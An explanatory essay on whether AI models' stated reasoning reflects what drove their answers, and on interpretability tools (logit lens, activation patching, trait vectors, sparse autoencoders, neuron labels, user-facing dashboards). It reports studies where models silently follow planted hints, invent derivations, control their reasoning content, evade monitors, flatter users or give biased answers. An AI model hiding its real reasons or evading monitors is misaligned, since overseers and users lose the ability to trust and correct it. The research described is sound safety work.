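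*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, gives an example of reasoning that only looks like a calculation. Without any hint, a model correctly multiplied 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 to get 0.234375. When the researchers put a wrong answer, 0.24609375, into the data surrounding the question, the model wrote out the same multiplication but gave that wrong answer as the result.

The standard test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful uses planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the stated reasoning should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

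The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail did not indicate honesty. Chen and colleagues also studied models rewarded in training for exploiting hints. These models learned to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

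Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the gap may come from more explicit hints, a changed version of the model, or a different standard for what counts as a mention. The standard does affect the result, since classifying the same cases a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Neither 25% nor 70% can therefore be treated as the rate at which language models are honest about their reasons.

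Models mentioned a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. They were therefore least likely to disclose that they had deferred to someone, which is also how an ordinary user is most likely to influence a chatbot, by telling it what she already thinks.

In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters because non-experts often read only the answer, and some companies show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the text itself.

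### Visible reasoning in late 2026

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them, though how often depends on the hint. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models on science questions that each model could answer correctly unaided. With a simple hint, such as an answer tag next to the question, every model switched to the hinted wrong answer more often than chance would explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed this least often. It silently followed the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong option with no hint. For two open-weight models, the difference was three points.

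The researchers also tried hints that a model had to work out before it could use them, such as a modular arithmetic problem whose result gave the wrong option. Silent switching then fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always wrote that it was doing so. The likely reason is that a model can do only so much computation while producing one token, so a longer calculation has to go through the text, where a reader can see it. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that models are less willing to act on a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

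This is reassuring about elaborate schemes, but most of the influences that worry an applicant or a patient are simple. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families a medical diagnosis task so hard that they needed written reasoning to solve it. The researchers compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. If it succeeds 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, then the fact must have influenced at least

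(50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%

of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that depended on written reasoning, and one clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

These results show that a model can write out reasoning it needs and still leave out something that affected the answer. They don't show that the models were biased, since a patient's sex may be good evidence for a diagnosis. But a model needs no long calculation to take account of a patient's sex, and the same would be true of an applicant's birthplace, so reading a chain of thought is a poor way to look for discrimination.

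Training can make a model's explanations more or less faithful to how it reached its answers. Dhoot and colleagues followed OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions, through its training. At an early stage, the model often followed hints, but it would typically work out the right answer, notice that the hint conflicted with it, and say that it was going along with the hint. After a stage that trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it more often invented a derivation of the hinted answer and presented it as its own reasoning. The study covers a single family of models, but it suggests that training for answers people prefer may also produce more convincing false explanations. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), by contrast, researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were right three-quarters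 of the time, and four changes to the training procedure substantially raised how often the models mentioned the hint.

The companies' own reports are mixed. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its later behaviour, but reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) disclosed that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. Visible reasoning is still worth reading because an admission in it is good evidence, though the absence of one is weak evidence and may be getting weaker.

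### What explanations do to their readers

Evidence indicates that people mostly can't recognise unfaithful explanations, which makes those explanations more harmful. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews several recent experiments with language models. In one, by Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025), deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Even unfaithful explanations increased people's trust. Other studies found that trust depended more on how an explanation was presented than on whether it was correct. People also trusted visible reasoning mainly when they agreed with the answer it led to, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Lincroft and colleagues describe more mixed results, with explanations inflating trust in some studies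 but bringing it closer to what the model deserved in others.

Trust in a system is harmful when it leads people to follow output that is wrong. Researchers can miss this over-reliance if they measure only overall accuracy. Suppose a bank employee reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she follows 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions, 60 by agreeing with the system and 10 by overruling it. With explanations, she follows 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so she makes 76 correct decisions. Her accuracy has improved, but she now misses 16 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 10, which is worse if her job is to catch them. The explanations have made her more likely to follow recommendations, but no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

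Huang and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations often have a negligible effect on over-reliance and on how well people perform the task. They report better results for cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its output. For example, an employee might have to enter her own decision before she can see the recommendation. Explanations also seem to work better when people ask for them, or when the system has just behaved unexpectedly.

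The experiments on New York flat prices fit this pattern, since the visible formula did no harm when people had made their own estimates first. Thinking first probably helps because it gives people something to compare the output with. It takes time, though, and an employee with a hundred files may start entering the first number that comes to mind. Careful thought also won't reveal the fact that decided a case if the explanation leaves it out.

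### When a partial explanation is enough

Wachter and colleagues would reply that this asks too much of explanations. They argue that an explanation should help a person act, and that she can act without understanding how the model works. They say it might help her understand why she got a particular decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one. Although they find no binding right to an explanation in EU data-protection law, they think lenders and others should give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

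For many complaints, an explanation of the individual decision seems to be enough. Suppose a lender's letter tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had not missed a payment in March, and she finds a bank statement showing that she paid on time. She has what she needs to contest the decision, and a complete account of the model would add nothing. But the explanation must be faithful to the model. If a chatbot wrote the letter and picked a plausible reason, she may correct the record and still not get the loan. The lender can rule this out by running the corrected application through the model before it sends the letter. As Lipton pointed out, there must also be a way to change the decision.

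The defence fails when an applicant's complaint is about the rule rather than her record. Suppose the model requires an income of £40,000 from applicants born in the country and £45,000 from those born abroad. An applicant born abroad earns £42,000, and the lender tells her that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. That is true, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. But she would also have got the loan on her present income if she had been born in the country. A lender that follows the sensible advice to mention only things people can change will never tell her this, because she can't change where she was born. She would find out only if she, or someone acting for her, could submit the same application with a different birthplace.

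## Reading a model's internal state

A lender's model that sets a higher income threshold for people born abroad must compute something from each applicant's birthplace. That computation happens in the model's activations, so someone who could read them might find the rule even if no letter to an applicant mentions it. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts and what they cause. Its methods turn activations into readouts, which can be words, scores or pictures.

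A readout may be evidence that information is present, for example that an activation contains the applicant's birthplace. Evidence that the model uses the information is stronger, because it means that changing the birthplace in the activation would change the decision. A complete account would be stronger still, showing that the decision depended only on the applicant's income and debts. An auditor needs only evidence of use to prove that the lender discriminates. Clearing the lender requires a complete account, which is much harder to get.

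### Words at every layer

The simplest readout, the logit lens, reuses a part that every language model already has. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a table of weights with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here h is the last layer's activation, norm rescales it, and W is the table. The logit lens replaces h with an earlier layer's activation, which gives the output the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

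Lincroft and colleagues display the results as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell lists the tokens closest to the activation at that position and layer. Early layers often give fragments or apparently unrelated words, and later layers converge on the answer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 is closest to "France", with "Paris" third.

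This is evidence that information about France is present at that point, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may overwrite it. The lens can also miss information that the model relies on, because training fits the table W to the last layer, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form that W doesn't match. A grid of single tokens is also a poor way to display anything that takes a phrase to express, such as "born abroad and recently missed a payment".

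### Moving an activation from one run to another

To find out whether the model uses an activation, researchers change it and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace it with the activation from a run on a slightly different prompt. The method takes three runs:

| Run | Prompt | Change to the activations | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The Eiffel Tower is in | None | Paris |
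| Target | The Colosseum is in | None | Rome |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in | One activation copied from the source run | Paris, if that activation carries the difference |

If the patched run gives "Paris", the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in the Colosseum prompt. If it still gives "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two landmarks was at some other layer or position. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the answer changed to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" above "Paris" for that activation, so the top word in a cell is only a rough guide to how the activation will affect the answer.

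A successful patch is good evidence that the model uses the patched activation, but only for one pair of prompts. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and prompts. A patch also replaces every number in the activation at once, so researchers can't tell from it which numbers represented the city. It also doesn't rule out that patching other activations would have had the same effect.

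Patching may add less than expected to an audit of a loan decision. An auditor who can submit two applications that differ only in birthplace can already see whether birthplace affects the decision. Patching would also show where in the model birthplace has its effect, which is more useful to a developer who wants to remove the rule than to an applicant harmed by it.

### A direction for a trait

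Some things people want to know about a chatbot, such as whether it is flattering them, don't correspond to a single word or a pair of prompts. Reading the reply may not be enough to tell, because a model can change its conclusion to please the user without sounding flattering.

A trait vector is a direction among a model's activations that tracks a behaviour of this kind. Karny and colleagues built six of them for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, covering traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (flattery). For each trait, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 questions and five pairs of instructions, one telling the model to show the trait and the other to show its opposite. Llama answered every question under every instruction, which made 400 answers. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked them, and the researchers dropped the answers that didn't show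 the intended behaviour clearly enough. They then averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the difference:

v = average activation when flattering − average activation when honest

To score a new conversation, they take the activation a at the last token of the user's message, just before the reply begins, and measure how far it extends along v:

s = a·v / ‖v‖²

The product a·v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. ‖v‖² is the same calculation with v as both lists.

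Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, and that the averages were (4, 3) for flattering answers and (1, 2) for honest ones. Then v = (3, 1) and ‖v‖² = 9 + 1 = 10, which gives these scores:

| Activation | a·v | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| Average honest answer (1, 2) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.5 |
| Average flattering answer (4, 3) | 12 + 3 = 15 | 1.5 |
| New conversation (2, 4) | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1.0 |
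| Another conversation (4, −2) | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1.0 |

A score of 1.0 here is halfway between the honest and flattering averages, though a user might take it for the maximum. The two averages are always exactly one unit apart, but their position on the scale varies from trait to trait, so a score means little until someone marks those two points. The last two rows have the same score although their activations are quite different, because the score measures only an activation's extent along v.

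Karny and colleagues then checked the scores. Claude wrote 100 new instructions for each trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared the levels with the resulting scores. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the points lie on a straight line. It was at least 0.90 for all six traits. They chose to read the model at layer 11 because it fitted best in the same comparison.

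This is good evidence that information about the traits is present and that the vectors detect it. But the comparison was with the level of flattery an instruction asked for, which is easier to detect than flattery that appears unprompted in a long conversation. Three people also rated 60 of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on average, so the instructions Claude wrote roughly matched what was intended.

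A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To test whether it does, researchers add v to the activations while the model is writing and see whether it becomes more flattering. Huang and colleagues review many studies in which this kind of intervention, called steering, produced the expected behaviour.

### Features and circuits

A trait vector can only detect a trait that somebody thought to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong needs an inventory of everything the model represents. The obvious items to list are neurons, units inside a layer that each produce a single number. A neuron "fires" when that number is far from zero.

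Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs and couldn't tell what it represented.

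A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from that list as closely as it can. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

where â is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them. Ideally, only a few features are active for any token and each has a meaning of its own. In the example above, there would be separate features for cats, chairs and bread.

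Huang and colleagues note that researchers have trained these autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The results have been mixed. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Attempts to use features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A good overall score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, because an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can also score well.

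Features show what information is present in a model. To study how the model uses that information, researchers trace how features influence one another from layer to layer, and they call the resulting map a circuit. They usually rely on transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to imitate a layer's computation, not just its activations.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The circuit included features for Texas between the question and the answer, though neither contained the word "Texas". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But the paper reports that its circuits gave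 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

The inventory can also list more features than the model has neurons. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the method on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using 589,824 features, or 16 for every neuron.

### Activations turned into sentences

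A non-expert who sees a list of active features still has to work out what they mean together. Newer methods give an activation to a second language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences.

One of these, the natural language autoencoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but produces a written description instead of a list of features. Huang and colleagues explain that it is trained to reconstruct the original activation, so a description is good if it preserves enough information to do that. Other methods, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, train the second model on questions and answers about the text the first model has processed. A person could then ask whether an activation contains the applicant's birthplace and get a reply in plain English. So far, most users are expert auditors, who look for hidden motives or for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying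 so.

These descriptions come closer than any other readout to letting non-experts ask a model their own questions. But they have the same problem as a chatbot's account of itself, because the second model, which writes them, is as opaque as the first and can also write fluent falsehoods. Rebuilding the activation from the description is a real check, but only on the description as a whole. If a description got nine things right and invented a tenth, the rebuilt activation might still be close to the original. The description is therefore at best evidence of what information the activation contains. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention such as patching.

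Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that produces single concepts and does not use a second language model. The paper starts from a comparison with the brain: people can report a deliberate plan but not the processing that keeps them upright. The lens looks for the reportable kind of content in a language model. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that it finds the concepts an activation is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activation's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts.

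The measurement works like the gradient behind a saliency map, except that it starts from an activation instead of an input. Suppose that raising one number in an activation by 0.1 raises the score for the word "Spanish" by 0.2 in one text and by 0.4 in another. The rates are 2 and 4, and the lens uses their average, 3. Because the lens measures how the activation affects the score, it doesn't have to assume, as the logit lens does, that an early layer uses the same format as the last one. But in this example the average is wrong for both texts, and a reader usually wants to know about one particular conversation.

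The lens also leaves out a good deal by design. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers interfered with a model's representation of the fact that a text was in Spanish. The model seemed to use this fact both to process the language automatically and to name the language and reason about it. The intervention disrupted only the naming and reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses what the lens displays, but also that it uses the same information in ways the lens doesn't show. A lender's model might therefore take an applicant's birthplace into account even if "foreign-born" never appeared on the display.

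Outsiders have begun to examine the method. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the reportable concepts appear within a band of intermediate layers, which suggests that a reader who looks elsewhere may find little. They discussed the work with one of the Anthropic researchers over several rounds, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. In *JLence*, a programmer rebuilt the lens from its published description and ran it on a Mac, using open-weight models with up to 9 billion weights. A numerical cross-check agreed with the calculation to within about 2%, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a displayed word means what a reader would take it to mean.

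### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed that neurons were too tangled to read directly. That belief has weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that plain neurons were as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features, and used those neurons to trace circuits. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the older view, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons have one main job and that researchers had misread the evidence.

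His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He co-wrote a 2020 paper that presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. When he looked again, he saw that both share a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

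Cammarata thinks that neurons come to respond to a mixture of things by starting with one idea and extending to related ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

The most quoted figures are for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have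 two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

The 70% figure comes from a sample of 500 neurons, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. It depends far more on what counts as one meaning. The essay acknowledges that the number changes with how one treats weak firings and how broadly one defines "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but points out that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The two figures come from different models as well as different methods.

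According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His other objection, according to the Hindustan Times, is that even if people can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is fanciful, but the difficulty is real because neurons can combine in so many ways. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, before counting larger groups,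 so a correct label for every neuron would still leave most of the possible interactions unexamined.

Others were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that the importance of combinations of neurons was an open question.

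The technical paper that followed in November answers the complaint about loose definitions better than the essay did. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe each neuron they tested in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the test was fairly easy because it compared passages where the neuron fired with random text. A label such as "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron fired for only some mentions of Colorado.

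In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced the neuron's values with ones that a second model had predicted from the description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does in the range where it matters most, but miss more than a quarter. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are mixtures.

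In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest why people disagree about how many meanings a neuron has. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and Saint John, though its jobs would seem unrelated from the questions alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata, but it doesn't settle whether a neuron always does the same thing.

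On completeness, the replies support Nanda's view. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the post, the 92.2% figure also leaves out a part of the Qwen model that processes every token. With that part included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

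A person reading one label a second would need more than three days without sleep to read the 286,000 labels for a single token. Software can read and summarise them, but the person then has to trust the summary.

Readable neurons can be useful even without a complete account of how a model works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more informative about "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Asking the model ordinary questions could easily fail to reveal this, because it may give the same answers whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

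### What a non-expert takes on trust

Another language model usually writes the labels that appear beside units, such as "personal names", but a non-expert is unlikely to wonder who wrote them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's in quality, but they also measured quality automatically. Their description of the "John" neuron does not mention John. It was meant to cover what makes the neuron fire, not what the neuron adds to the output, but a non-expert might not know that these differ.

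Labels also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of open models, shows two labels for the same unit in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-4 Turbo described the unit as responding to personal names or locations, while GPT-5 described it as responding to mentions of a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals. Neither label has an accuracy score, so a visitor has no basis for choosing between them.

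Someone also has to choose which layer and token position to read, and which method to use. Karny and colleagues explain why they read layer 11 at the last token of the user's message, but a person looking at a coloured display of the scores would not see that choice or know what scores another layer would have given. There are even more options for the method, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of variants on the logit lens and points readers to a decision table for picking one and a benchmark for comparing them.

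A non-expert will struggle most to judge how researchers validated a readout. An R² of 0.90 sounds impressive whether the scores matched the model's behaviour or only its instructions, and so does 95% accuracy, whatever cases the readout had to tell apart. She would need to know what the researchers compared the readout with, whether they changed the activation to see the effect, and whether they tested the readout on the kind of conversation she is having.

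She can check some things herself if the model is open. Neuronpedia hosts readouts for many open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Its pages include a field for testing a unit, so she could enter her own name and see whether the "personal names" unit fires. A few tests could show her that a label is wrong, but not that it is complete. She can't run these tests on a closed chatbot, because the activations stay on the company's servers. The company decides which readout to use, at which layer and with whose labels, and whether anyone outside sees it.

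## What non-experts do with readings of a model's internals

Researchers have built most readouts for other researchers. Huang and colleagues propose the name "neural representation interaction" for any use of a model's internals by the people who work with it. They sort 11 existing interfaces by what a person can do with the internals (inspect, steer or edit them), which internals the interface reaches, what those internals stand for, such as a concept or a fact about the user, and what the interface is for. Only three of the 11 are for lay users. All three read activations, and only one lets the user change anything.

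### A chatbot's guesses about its user

TalkTuner shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, then trained simple classifiers to predict these attributes from the chatbot's activations. A panel beside the chat shows the current guess for each attribute and a confidence percentage. The user can also fix an attribute at a chosen value. The software then shifts the activations toward that value, and the chatbot answers again.

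Nineteen people used it to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Sixteen were students or researchers and most had a background in science or technology, so they were not typical non-experts. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education matched what people said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

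A readout needs to match the model's guess about a user, even when that guess is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The panel apparently displayed the model's mistaken guess accurately.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the control for his social class to low, and got an eight-day trip. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". Chen and colleagues had not anticipated the shortened trip, but they had seen something similar in their own tests. The chatbot first offered direct flights to Hawaii, then said there were none after they set the user's class to low.

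This readout comes closer than any other tried on non-experts to making a chatbot inspectable, because a participant could ask her own question, change one thing and compare the answers. But the pin pushes the activations with a fixed strength that the researchers chose after trying a few questions, so the effect may be larger than anything in an ordinary conversation. It also pushes them along a different direction from the one used for the panel's readings, because a second set of classifiers changed the answers more reliably. And a chatbot that picks its tokens partly at random may give a different answer the second time even if nothing has changed. A user who suspects bias should repeat the comparison several times, and then try it without the controls by telling the chatbot that she is someone else.

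Five participants found it uncomfortable to see on the panel what the chatbot inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. One of them still preferred seeing and adjusting the guesses to having them hidden.

### Predicting a chatbot's personality

The other two interfaces for lay users describe the chatbot instead of the user. To test the first, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a companion chatbot that would offer emotional support. Each person then predicted how strongly the chatbot would show eight pairs of opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. After that, 42 of them saw a "sunburst", a ring-shaped chart with a wedge for each trait and longer wedges for stronger traits. Software calculated the wedges from the instructions, using trait vectors. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone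 chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and could go back to revise it.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed. The researchers interpret this as an optimism bias and conclude that users can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions.

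That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers compared the predictions with the scores behind the chart, not with the chatbots' behaviour. For all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it, so the predictions got the order roughly right and were wrong mainly about the level. But the level depends on the scale, and a participant who rated empathy nine out of ten couldn't have known that 100% meant the most extreme result the researchers had obtained from instructions written to maximise the trait. Some of the vectors were also weak. Scores from the one for hallucination (making things up) had an R² of only 0.34 against the level of the trait that test instructions asked for. Karny and colleagues also caution that converting people's coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look too extreme.

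The chart did not change what people built. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 versions of their instructions on average, against 1.58 for those who didn't, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. It also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Still, those who saw it rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

They also reported more trust in the chatbot, 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042), but this result is fragile. It was the only one of seven comparisons made after the chat to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and if the chart had no effect, seven independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time. The people shown the chart had also started out slightly more trusting, and the growth in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

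Perhaps the task was too easy for the chart to matter, since most sensible instructions produce an acceptable supportive chatbot. The chart also didn't show which words in the instructions to change. One participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty and saw on the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritise them, but she had no obvious way to act on this, and she later caught the chatbot presenting false information.

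### A live display, and what counted as a right answer

The same team's second trial, in 2026, was larger and better designed. Karny and colleagues had 246 people chat with two chatbots for ten minutes each, one a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 saw a sunburst calculated once from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw one that updated after every message. The live version also kept a history of each trait and flagged the biggest swing. Participants rated six traits before and after each chat, and the researchers calculated an error for each set of ratings:

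error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

Ratings and scores both ran from −1 to 1. After the second chat, people with either display had smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36). Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among participants. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means the average person with a display did better than about 64% of those without one. Errors were also smaller with the live display than with the static one, by a similar margin (d = −0.32). The displays helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

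As in the first trial, though, the "right answers" were the scores behind the display. Before the chat, participants filled in the form with the sunburst beside it, so a careful person could do well by copying. Karny and colleagues accept that this part mainly checked whether people could read the chart. They defend the ratings made after the chat by arguing that people had to judge the whole conversation, which no single reading could summarize. That rules out simple copying, but the live display kept a score for every turn, and someone who averaged those by eye would do well without paying attention to the chatbot's replies.

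One participant, by contrast, ignored the display and judged the role-playing chatbot by what it wrote. The participant had asked it for advice on making friends and breaking into audiobook narration. The replies read as supportive, and the participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, +1. The average score was −0.38. This gap of 1.38 would produce an error of √(1.38² ÷ 6) = 0.56 even if the other five ratings had been perfect. Karny and colleagues present this as a user missing what the display revealed. But the score could equally have been wrong about the chatbot, or have measured something other than what most people mean by empathy.

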